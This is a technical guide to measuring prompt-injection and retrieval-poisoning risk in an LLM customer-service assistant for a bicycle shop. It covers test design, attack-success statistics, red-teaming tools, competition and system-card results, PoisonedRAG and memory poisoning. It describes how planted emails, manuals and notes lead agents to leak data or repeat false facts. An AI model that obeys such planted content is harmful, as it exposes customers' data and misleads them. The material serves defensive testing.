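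The shop could instead put its rule in the system prompt, telling the assistant never to reveal one customer's order to another. This may make the model less likely to request the order, but nothing stops the request if the model makes it anyway. Gupta and colleagues found that with a neutral system prompt, 25% of the requests that Gemma 3 27B had refused in chat led to unsafe calls. Explicit safety reminders cut this to 3%. For Qwen3-14B, the share fell from 63% to 39%, and for Mistral-7B only from 25% to 23%.

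A reminder can therefore be worth having, but it does not enforce anything, and an attacker may be able to read it. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control.

Permission tests cannot replace injection tests, because an attacker can do harm with actions the system allows. The assistant must be able to email customers, so an injected instruction that leads it to promise a refund or pass on a fraudulent link can harm a customer even if every permission check works correctly.

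### Single messages and long conversations

OWASP tells testers to run single-turn tests (one message and one response) separately from multi-turn tests, which continue over a conversation. It warns that safety constraints may hold on the first turn and fail by the tenth or later. A combined score could hide such failures if most of the tests were single-turn.

For the shop, a multi-turn test would be a series of follow-up messages on the same ticket. The tester should record whether a failure occurs and, if so, on which turn it first occurs. These tests are harder to repeat exactly because each new message may depend on the assistant's last reply.

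Long conversations can also fail for technical reasons. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the application eventually has to shorten or drop part of the conversation. OWASP tells testers to fill this space deliberately, and to test tool errors and half-finished tasks. For example, a tester might make the order tool fail midway through a ticket and check that the assistant does not invent a delivery date or retry with other customers' order numbers.

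### Testing with benign inputs

A system that refuses everything would pass every injection test. OWASP therefore asks for positive testing, which checks that the system still behaves correctly with harmless inputs. These tests measure how often a filter blocks harmless messages (false alarms) and whether a defence stops the assistant from doing its job.

The most informative benign inputs look a little like attacks. In the shop, a customer might ask staff to disregard an earlier message because it gave the wrong address, or forward a suspicious email and ask whether it is genuine. Repair manuals consist largely of instructions, so a filter that reacts to commands could block much of the help library. The tester should also add plenty of routine tickets and run the full set with and without the defence to see what changes.

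Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance. Gupta and colleagues' 20 rules wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model. If the shop received 500 honest tickets a day, a filter with a 2% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about ten of them. Staff could review ten tickets, but a larger company with 50,000 honest tickets a day would have about a thousand to review.

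A model can also look safer than it is because it is less useful. Command R 7B had the lowest unsafe-call rate in the same study. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on just 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B, so its low rate came partly from using tools less often. Training can have a similar effect. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, teaching models to refuse harmful requests in text led two of them, Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to stop calling the tool on benign requests.

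Some published benchmarks leave out benign inputs. Shahin and Alsmadi (2026), in *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, asked ten Llama models whether each of 100 adversarial prompts was safe. The best model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, identified 76% of them as unsafe, but a model that answered "unsafe" every time would have scored 100%.

Shahin and Alsmadi limited replies to ten tokens and counted any reply without the word "unsafe" as a verdict of "safe". Two base models, which had no training in following instructions, scored 0%. They may have missed the danger or failed to answer in the expected form, and the scoring doesn't distinguish between the two. The benchmark also measures only how well models classify prompts, not whether an application built on one of them would carry out an injected instruction.

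### What the open-source tools automate

Tools can automate much of the repetitive work in this procedure. Garak, PyRIT and promptfoo send attacks to a system and score the responses, but they differ in what they can observe.

**Garak** is a command-line scanner from the chip company NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, it has more than 190 probes, each sending prompts designed to expose a particular weakness. Other components can reword or translate the prompts before they are sent, and detectors check the responses. Garak can test a bare model or a complete application. By default, it collects five responses to each prompt. It logs the prompts, responses and scores, so an auditor can check the detectors' verdicts later.

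Garak's *FAQ* says that the tool's results lack scientific validity because the probes do not share a common scale. A 90% pass rate on one probe and 80% on another therefore do not show which weakness is worse. Garak can also rank a model against a group of others, but garak's *Calibration* cautions that a model may rank well and still have a low pass rate if the others did badly too.

Detectors also make mistakes. Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how the developers test detectors on responses whose correct classification is known. Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are failures, and recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags. The developers have not evaluated every detector. Detectors that search for a fixed marker can miss successful attacks that don't produce it.

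Garak's probe for agents, Agent Breaker, has a language model study each tool and write attacks for it, with up to five attempts per tool by default. Each turn starts a new conversation, so although Garak describes the probe as multi-turn, it does not test whether an agent weakens over a long session. The probe verifies success by talking to the agent and having a separate model judge the responses, so a tester would still want to check the tool logs to confirm that the action took place.

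**PyRIT**, from Microsoft's AI red team, is better suited to long conversations because it can use one model to attack another and adapt each message to the last reply. Microsoft's *PyRIT* lists a command-line scanner, a graphical interface for running attacks by hand, and a programming framework. The tool can reach complete applications through web connections or an automated browser.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a joint project with OWASP, found that PyRIT handled prompts, scoring and logging well. But PyRIT scored the model's text and could not observe tool calls or changes in an agent's state without additional integration. The evaluation may describe an older version, because it says PyRIT stored results in DuckDB, whereas Microsoft's current documentation lists SQLite and Azure SQL. Microsoft now lets users write their own scoring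 logic, so a tester could check the shop's mail records through PyRIT but would have to build the connection.

**Promptfoo** automates some of the tailoring by generating attacks from a description of the application's purpose. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* counts 157 plugins, which write the attacks. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* explains that separate components, called strategies, control how the attacks are delivered. For indirect injection, the tester has to identify the part of the prompt that holds untrusted data, according to Promptfoo's *Indirect Prompt Injection Plugin*. If the shop's tester names the ticket text but forgets the delivery note, the tool will not test the note.

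Promptfoo's web-page test can observe real requests, an advantage over a tool that reads only replies. It relies on Promptfoo's cloud service, and the tracking server captures whatever the agent sends. Testers should use invented secrets, since a successful test with real ones would send them to an outside company.

All three tools leave important decisions to people. The Cloud Security Alliance says that PyRIT needs an expert to set the strategy and interpret the findings, and that the choice of attacking and scoring models affects the quality of the results. Someone also has to read a sample of the transcripts, including runs marked as passes, because a faulty detection can make a weak system look secure. Giskard, which makes another scanner, warns users that a scan with no findings means only that the generated scenarios did not break the agent.

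## Measuring how often injection succeeds

The usual measure of how often injection succeeds is the attack success rate. If 6 of the shop's 300 test delivery notes get the assistant to email the marker, the rate is 2%. Two careful testers could report very different rates for the same assistant, because each has to decide which goal to test, what counts as an attempt, how hard the attacker tries and how to detect a success.

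### What the rate depends on

A public competition shows how much these choices matter. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 people planted instructions in emails, code, web pages and other material that AI agents read. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, worked on it with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers.

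Participants could watch how an agent responded before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues calculate their published rates per attempt. A tester who counted only the attacks that looked promising enough to submit would report a rate four times as high.

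The success rate also changes if the tester counts scenarios instead of attempts. Only 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, but participants found at least one working attack in 13 of its 37 scenarios. The share of scenarios is closer to what a system's owner wants to know, because an attacker needs only one attack that works.

The method used to detect a successful attack can halve the measured success rate. In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges to count as a success. One used a program to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and the other scored the agent's final reply, mainly on whether it hid the attack from the user. About 16% of attempts got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action, but only about half of those also passed the second judge, which gave the published rate of 8.5%. If the bicycle shop's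 assistant sends a customer's address to a stranger, the harm is done whether or not the reply mentions it, so the shop should use the first judge's figure.

Success rates also vary with the goal and the setting. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that call tools, 3.1% on agents that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.5% on coding agents. The differences can be much larger for a single model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards.

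Finally, the rate depends on what the attacker knows. Contest participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew which tool call to target. Real attackers usually have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as the frequency of attacks in the real world.

### The effect of repeated attempts

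An attacker who fails can often try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 50 attempts | After 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
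| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

At a 2% success rate, an attacker could send the shop 50 tickets in an afternoon and have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

But real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the risk when some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 4% of the time in half of a test's scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 2%, but after 50 attempts per scenario, the attacker will have succeeded in only about 44% of the scenarios, because more attempts don't help in the half where attacks never succeed.

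Two published results are lower than the formula predicts. Opus 4.6 had a 17.8% injection success rate on a single attempt, from which the formula predicts 86% after ten attempts, but the actual rate was 78.6% after 200. Claude Fable 5 had a 0.6% rate on a single attempt, from which the formula predicts 8.6% within 15 attempts, but Anthropic reports 6.5%.

The formula underestimates the risk when attackers learn from earlier attempts, rewording those that failed and reusing successful ideas elsewhere. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes in the contest rose roughly in line with attempts, but for several models there were periods when successes rose faster. They suggest that participants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

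Attempts against different victims are not independent either. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. The AI assistants reading those inboxes may run the same model with the same settings, so an email that fools one is likely to fool many others. If an attack works on 0.1% of attempts on average, the attacker might expect to compromise one inbox, but that average is a poor guide to how bad the worst email would be.

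Measuring success after 1, 10 and 50 attempts is therefore better than calculating the 10- and 50-attempt rates from the single-attempt rate. The formula is still useful for quickly checking whether a small single-attempt rate is low enough.

### Choosing the number of runs

Suppose none of 300 attempts succeeds. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but cannot rule out a rate just under that. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

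If n independent injection attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p, which gives roughly 3/n when n is large. A tester can also use the rule to plan the number of attempts. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

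A tester needs about 385 independent attempts to estimate an injection success rate near 10% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. A test with 50 attempts could not reliably show that a new filter had reduced the rate from 10% to 7%.

The tester also has to divide the runs between different attacks and repeats of the same attack. Repeats matter because a model can respond differently to the same attack each time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing in all five runs, the default number in garak. The tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

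But repeats add less information than new attacks. If the shop's tester runs 60 attacks five times each, the five runs of each attack tend to have similar results. In the worst case, the 300 runs provide little more information than 60 would, and 60 failed attempts only rule out success rates above 5%. A reasonable compromise is to try many attacks a few times each, then repeat any that succeed or come close.

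The rule of three also applies to published results of zero. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. This is a strong result, but up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. That limit assumes the 129 scenarios are a random sample of the situations in which people use the agent, which test scenarios rarely are.

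### AgentDojo and the early agent tests

Much of the work on measuring injection against agents builds on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. Its simulated agents manage email and calendars, make bank transfers, book travel and send workplace messages. Each security case combines an ordinary user request with an attacker's goal, with the attacker's text placed where a stranger's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email.

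*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that after each run of the AgentDojo benchmark, a program inspects the simulated environment to see whether the attack succeeded, for example whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. This avoids relying on another model's judgment. AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal on its own, as if the user had requested it, to check whether the agent can carry it out. Without this baseline, an agent that could not make a bank transfer would appear to resist attacks on the bank account.

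The 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models are out of date and AgentDojo describes its own attacks as relatively simple. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute reported on agent-hijacking tests based on AgentDojo. New attacks developed for the model under test worked much more often than the existing ones, and repeating attempts raised the success rate further. A low success rate for the original attacks was therefore a poor guide to how the model would fare against a determined attacker.

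Researchers still use AgentDojo to compare defences. *StepGuard* (2026) used it to test a guard model that checks an agent's tool calls, and measured both attack success and how many ordinary tasks the agent could still complete. It also used AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. AgentDyn includes helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence that ignores every outside instruction would fail some ordinary tasks.

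### The competition on indirect injection

Competitions let people experiment with attacks instead of relying on the benchmark's fixed set. Gray Swan's contest offered $40,000 in prizes and included 13 models from nine developers. Its scenarios covered online shopping, healthcare, finance, software development and other work. The contest hid the models' names and gave each participant a different set of aliases to discourage people from choosing targets by reputation.

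Every model was vulnerable to some attacks. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% against Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a science test, but their attack success rates differed considerably. Across the 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance to attack, which could easily be due to chance. They conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability, as results from ART, an earlier agent competition, also suggested in 2025.

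The comparison is not perfectly fair. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. Most models ran without "thinking", the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran with it. Still, most models faced a similar number of attackers, and their ranking stayed largely the same throughout the contest.

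To compare the models on identical attacks, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Opus 4.5 again had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in the contest, had a rate of 45%, below Qwen3 VL 235B at 53% and Nova 1 Premier at 51%. These rates are much higher than those in the contest because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model.

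Success rates also depended heavily on which model an attack came from. The 44 attacks in the set that had fooled Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who develops attacks on a weak model could therefore give a strong model a perfect score without having tested it seriously. If the shop develops its attacks on a small, free model, they may not be a good test when it later moves its assistant to a stronger one.

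### The newest figures from developers

Developers publish their own measurements in system cards, the reports on capability and safety that accompany a new model. The September 2026 cards from Anthropic and OpenAI contain detailed injection results, and Anthropic's also includes results for a Google model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of attacks that the model resisted, which the table converts to a success rate.

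| Test | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed attack set, within 15 attempts | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Same test | Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Same test | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker, coding tasks, per attempt, without injection filters | Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% |
| Same test | Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% |
| Same test | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% |
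| OpenAI's automated attacker, indirect injection, per query | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |

The first three rows can reasonably be compared because they use the same fixed set of 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. However, Gray Swan tested the Claude models without filters designed for injection, while Anthropic understands that the other companies' models ran as publicly available, perhaps with extra safeguards. The Claude models did have general safety classifiers, which sometimes passed a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs and made little difference to the success rate, but the 1.0% is the rate for the two models together.

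OpenAI's 0.21% should not be included in that comparison, because OpenAI used its own scenarios, attacker and scoring, and averaged over single queries. Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1% on a single attempt therefore doesn't show that it is twice as resistant as Astra. OpenAI's figures are better for comparing its own results. Astra's resistance to indirect injection was 99.79%, up from 96.23%, so the share of successful attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Its resistance to direct injection was 99.99%.

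*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that a related model, GPT-6 Sol, also scored 99.99% on direct injection. If Sol and Astra took the same indirect injection test, attacks succeeded about 14 times as often on Sol. A company that switched from Astra to Sol could not rely on Astra's score, even though the models share the GPT-6 name and a developer.

Older cards are even easier to misread. VentureBeat compared the spring 2026 cards for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI tested known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services, and reported a robustness score of 0.963, or a 3.7% failure rate. Anthropic used an attacker that adapts, and reported that 31.5% of attempts succeeded in a browser without safeguards. With safeguards on, Anthropic's figure dropped to 0.5%, so either company could appear far ahead depending on which Anthropic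 figure a buyer used.

The same model can also get a different score on a new version of a test. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test in July. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8%. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. The September test had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and its setup had changed, so the higher rates do not show that either model had become weaker.

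Anthropic also stopped reporting results for models that participants had targeted in recent competitions. Those models tend to do worse because participants wrote some of the attacks specifically for them. Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer to them, but every model still on the chart faces attacks designed for other models, whereas a determined attacker would write new ones.

Even a corrected score may come from a flawed run. Gray Swan found that some earlier tests labelled "without thinking" had used thinking because a default setting had changed. Anyone comparing results across cards should check for such corrections, along with the model version and settings. Newer models have appeared since September. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November card, which has a section on injection.

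### The dispute over fixed attack sets

A fixed set of attacks lets the shop run the same 300 before and after it changes the system prompt. A clear change in the score is then probably due to the new prompt. The test is easy to repeat, and another tester can check it. It also catches regressions, where an attack that used to fail starts working again.

A fixed set of test attacks becomes less useful over time, because developers train models to resist known attacks and attackers invent new ones. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models score close to the maximum. Anthropic warns that fixed sets can create a false sense of security, since a model may resist familiar patterns and remain vulnerable to new ones. It cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, which found that published defences did far worse against attackers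 who adapted to them than in their original evaluations.

In Anthropic's results, the model that performed best on a fixed set of attacks was the most vulnerable of three models under sustained attack. Fable 5.1 is Anthropic's best model on Gray Swan's fixed set, where coding attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Gray Swan then gave an automated attacker called Shade, which refines its attacks as it goes, 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Without injection filters, Shade succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios against Fable 5.1, 27 against Opus 5 and 7 against Sonnet 5.

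Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test. Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios, and a real attacker would not know the target so well or get 200 attempts without attracting attention, so the results don't estimate how often real attacks succeed. They do show that a system can score low on known attacks and still have plenty of weaknesses for a persistent attacker to find.

Automated attackers also help developers improve their models. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming agent, while trying to preserve their ability to do legitimate work, and credits this approach for Astra's improvement. However, a model trained this way may learn to resist only one attacker's methods. OpenAI took half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker it had kept out of training, which gives better evidence that the resistance carries over to other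 attackers. Testers of injection defences could also take prompts from an attacker kept out of training.

The results of adaptive tests depend on the attacker's skill and budget, so a failed attack may only show that the attacker lacked enough of either. An automated attacker can also become outdated. Gray Swan trained Shade on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the latest ones, so a new model could do well partly because it differs from the models Shade was trained on.

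Repeated competitions are one way to keep the attacks current. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's indirect injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty for attacks on production agents, including the software around the model. The bounty should reveal more about finished products than a test of the model alone, although a product's defences may change soon afterwards.

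The shop can both run a fixed set of attacks after every change and hire someone to attack the assistant adaptively before a major release. Any adaptive attack that works should then be added to the fixed set. The report should present the two results in separate parts, because their average would not describe how the assistant did on either test.

### How much a pass is worth

The NCSC argues that injection may never be fully removed, so even a very good result would not show that the assistant is immune. In the NCSC's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C suggests that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

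Some security specialists doubt that a partial defence is good enough. Willison (2025) rejects the common argument that a 99% effective defence is worthwhile because no security fix is perfect. He points out that parameterised queries fully prevent SQL injection, and that databases would not be safe if these queries worked only 99% of the time. Repeated attempts strengthen his argument, because a 1% failure rate gives an attacker who keeps trying a good chance of eventually succeeding.

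Developers reply that the model need not be the only defence. Anthropic uses probes that inspect incoming material for injected instructions and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. If a model followed 2% of injected instructions and a separate filter missed 10% of them, only 0.2% would succeed, provided the two failures were independent. They may not be, because text that looks like ordinary business correspondence could fool both.

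Adding probes, one such layer, reduced Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05% of attempts. The number of scenarios in which Shade succeeded at least once fell less sharply, from 31 to 18, so the probes were less effective against an attacker who could keep trying. Opus 4.6 had the same weakness in a graphical interface, where safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

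Both sides can be right, depending on what a successful attack could do. Suppose the shop's assistant resists all 300 attacks in a well-designed test. A remaining success rate of up to 1% might be acceptable if the worst outcome is a wrong answer about opening hours, but not if one successful email could disclose every customer's address. In that case, the shop should restrict the order tool, whatever the score. The NCSC post mentions a simple rule for such restrictions: when a model processes material from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level.

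A pass is therefore evidence only about the attacks tried, the number of attempts made and the configuration tested. It can show that a new version is better than the old one, or that an attack takes more effort than before. It is no longer valid once the shop changes the model, prompt or tools, and it becomes less useful as attackers develop new methods.

The shop can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets. David C expects attackers will usually have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls may be an early warning. If the shop logs these failures and blocks a sender after five suspicious tickets, an attacker with a 2% success rate per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding, compared with 64% if they could send 50 tickets. The attacker could open more accounts, so the tester should check whether similar tickets from different senders also trigger the alert.

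## Testing retrieval stores, memory and agent add-ons for planted content

Planted content can influence a system long after the attacker has gone. An injection in an email affects whoever asks about that email, but a tampered manual in the bicycle shop's help library can affect every customer who asks about the product as long as a copy remains.

Planted content can be false information rather than instructions. If a planted manual gives the wrong torque for a brake bolt, the assistant may repeat the figure while following its developers' rules, and a filter that looks for injected commands won't catch it. Testers therefore check whether planted text can make the assistant give false information as well as take unwanted actions.

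### Following one document from upload to answer

Suppose a supplier uploads a PDF manual for a new disc brake. To test this route, the tester writes a manual for an invented brake, with a name that appears nowhere else and a made-up warranty period of 19 months. As in other injection tests, OWASP wants the document to take the real route into the system. The manual passes through seven stages:

1. Upload: The tester puts the file in the suppliers' folder from an ordinary supplier's account, then checks whether that account can also overwrite another supplier's manual.
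2. Parsing: A library extracts the text. The tester compares the result with the visible page. The tester also submits malformed and oversized files to look for conventional flaws in the library.
3. Splitting: The software cuts the text into chunks, because a whole manual would take up too much of the model's input. The tester reads the stored chunks to see whether the warranty statement is still in one piece and still carries the supplier's name.
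4. Indexing: Another model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. The tester checks which accounts can write to the index directly, since they could bypass any checks on the folder.
5. Retrieval: When a customer asks a question, the software finds the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Some systems then use a reranker, a second model that sorts these candidates more carefully. The tester asks realistic questions and records whether the test chunk comes back, and at what rank.
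6. Insertion: The application adds the top few chunks to the model's input. The tester reads the complete input to see whether it separates the supplier's text from the developers' instructions.
7. Answer: The model replies and may call a tool. The tester looks for the 19 months in the reply and for unexpected calls in the logs, and checks that the staff dashboard does not run code or load images from the manual.

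According to OWASP, many failures in retrieval systems come from the pipeline or its configuration, and tests that only send prompts will not catch them. OWASP therefore recommends that the testing team include someone who knows search engineering.

### Retrieval and response as separate results

OWASP tells testers to confirm that the system retrieves a test document before they test whether the model acts on it. Otherwise, a correct answer could mean either that the model resisted the planted text or that the system never retrieved it.

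Suppose the tester asks 200 questions about brake warranties. The test chunk reaches the model for 40 of them, and the assistant repeats the false warranty period in 30 of its replies. The overall success rate is 15%, but the model repeated the claim in 75% of the cases where it received the chunk. Most replies omitted the claim because the search hadn't retrieved the chunk. If the shop later changed its search settings, the overall rate could rise sharply even with the same model.

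The tester should use less relevant documents as well as one written to rank first in the results. OWASP asks for the less relevant ones because a reranker or a search that combines several methods can return unexpected chunks.

The invented brake shows whether planted text can reach the assistant's answers, but it is an easy test because no genuine document contradicts the false claim. The tester should also plant a false statement about a real product in a test copy of the system and compare the answers before and after, to see whether the planted text can outweigh the genuine manuals. A third version of the document can contain an instruction to email a harmless marker, to test whether text in the library can trigger a tool. This version uses the same paired detection as the delivery-note test.

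### Access rights, source labels and deletion

A document store can also reveal data to the wrong people. Suppose the shop adds its wholesale price list so that staff can search it from the dashboard. The tester queries the index directly, with a staff member's rights and then with a customer's, and checks that the results match the permissions on the original files. If the customer's query returns the price list, OWASP counts the test as failed even if the model declines to use it, because the data has already crossed the trust boundary.

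This check does not need the model, so the tester can run it for every class of user and document. The tester should also try to reconstruct documents from a copy of the index, as someone with a stolen backup might. If the reconstruction works, the shop has to protect the embeddings as carefully as the documents.

Source labels need a different test. A chunk often carries an author, a date or a confidence score, and the search or the prompt may favour chunks that look official. The tester uploads the same passage several times with different author labels, for example the supplier's real name, no name and the shop's own technical team. If the forged label improves the passage's rank or makes the assistant more likely to treat it as true, the shop is trusting a field that an attacker can fill in. The application could instead set the label from the account that uploaded the file.

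Finally, the tester deletes the test manual from the folder and asks the same questions again. The nightly job may copy new files into the index without removing old ones, and a cache (a temporary store of recent results) may keep returning the chunk after the index has dropped it. Deletion is the main remedy for planted content, but deleting a tampered manual from the shop's folder doesn't fix the problem if the manual stays in the index. OWASP calls for the same check on documents that someone has corrected or restricted.

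### PoisonedRAG and later tests of its result

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurement of document-store poisoning. One test used Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, with a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. For each target question, the researchers chose a wrong answer and planted five texts in the store. The system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the target questions, although the attacker could not see the store's contents or query the search model or the language model.

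Five planted texts can be enough to poison answers from a store of 2.7 million because they only have to outrank the few passages about the same subject. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that for most target questions, only one of the top five passages from the original store contained the correct answer.

They then added correct passages for each of their 100 target questions. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% with five extra passages per question and to 3% with thirty, which made the store only about 0.1% bigger. A language model wrote the extra passages, and the researchers made them match the target questions closely, so they were more likely to be retrieved than ordinary documents would be. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a typical store would fare, but it suggests that the shop's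 advice on a common problem, covered in a dozen documents, is harder to corrupt than its advice on a rare part with a single manual. The tester should choose some questions of each kind.

A reranker also helps. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured PoisonedRAG's success rate with and without one. They trained two rerankers on ordinary documents, with no examples of attacks, and each cut the success rate by more than half. Their setup also standardised the candidate passages before reranking, which the shop's software may not do, and attackers can adapt to a reranker.

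The table shows PoisonedRAG's results on Natural Questions, all for an attacker without access to the search model.

| Study | Language model | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | PaLM 2 | Original store, five planted texts per question | 97% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Original store | 62% |
| Same study | GPT-4o-mini | Five extra correct passages per question | 11% |
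| Same study | GPT-4o-mini | Thirty extra correct passages per question | 3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama3-8B | No reranker | 72.6% |
| Same study | Llama3-8B | With either of two rerankers | 34.8% or 31.6% |

The first two rows show different results for the same store. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because they had to replace the original language model, which is no longer available. *DenialRAG* (2026) supports this explanation. It compared five attacks, each using a single planted document, on eight models from four companies, and no attack was the most effective on all eight.

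Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confundo* that many published attacks are also weaker in real systems, which split documents into pieces and receive questions in varied wording. Researchers often test with documents so short that splitting never cuts the planted text. They also tend to ask the target question in exactly the words the attacker expected, although a slight change in wording could halve an attack's effectiveness. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that attacks did worse in conversations, where the system rewrote the customer's question before searching.

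Hu and colleagues warn against concluding that the original result was exaggerated and the shop has little to worry about. An attack may fail on the shop's assistant because it was designed for a simplified laboratory system, so a tester who used only such attacks could give the shop a false sense of security.

Some attacks also withstand added correct passages better than PoisonedRAG does. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced one that needs a single planted text per question. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, its more durable variant succeeded 88% of the time on the original store, 50% with five extra correct passages per question and 20% with thirty. PoisonedRAG succeeded 3% of the time with thirty.

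### Whether a defence works or just changes the errors

Defences against planted documents vary widely in effectiveness. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the original store, a filter that looks for unnatural text reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 60%. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the model uses the passages, reduced it to 5% and raised the share of correct answers from 27% to 68%. About a quarter of the questions still got neither the correct answer nor the attacker's. For a customer who needs the torque for a brake bolt, a different wrong figure is little better than the attacker's.

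The attack success rate can also hide errors that the defence itself causes. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) asked each question with clean and poisoned documents, each with the defence on and off. They found that defences could prevent the attacker's answer on some questions but cause it on others. If a defence fixed ten answers and spoiled four others, the success rate would show only a net improvement of six.

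They also distinguish an answer that mentions the attacker's claim from one that endorses it. An assistant that says "one manual gives 19 months, but the manufacturer gives 24" has handled the conflict well, even though the reply contains the false figure. Whether a test counts mentions or only endorsements can change which defence ranks first. For the shop, this means running the same questions in all four conditions and having a person read the answers that changed.

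### Memory that lasts between sessions

The shop's assistant writes case notes that serve as its memory, so an injection that works once can keep working. If a ticket gets the assistant to save a false note, the note can affect every later ticket from the same customer, even if the customer only asks ordinary questions. OWASP lists memory poisoning among the main threats to agents and tells testers to consider persistence across sessions when they prioritise findings.

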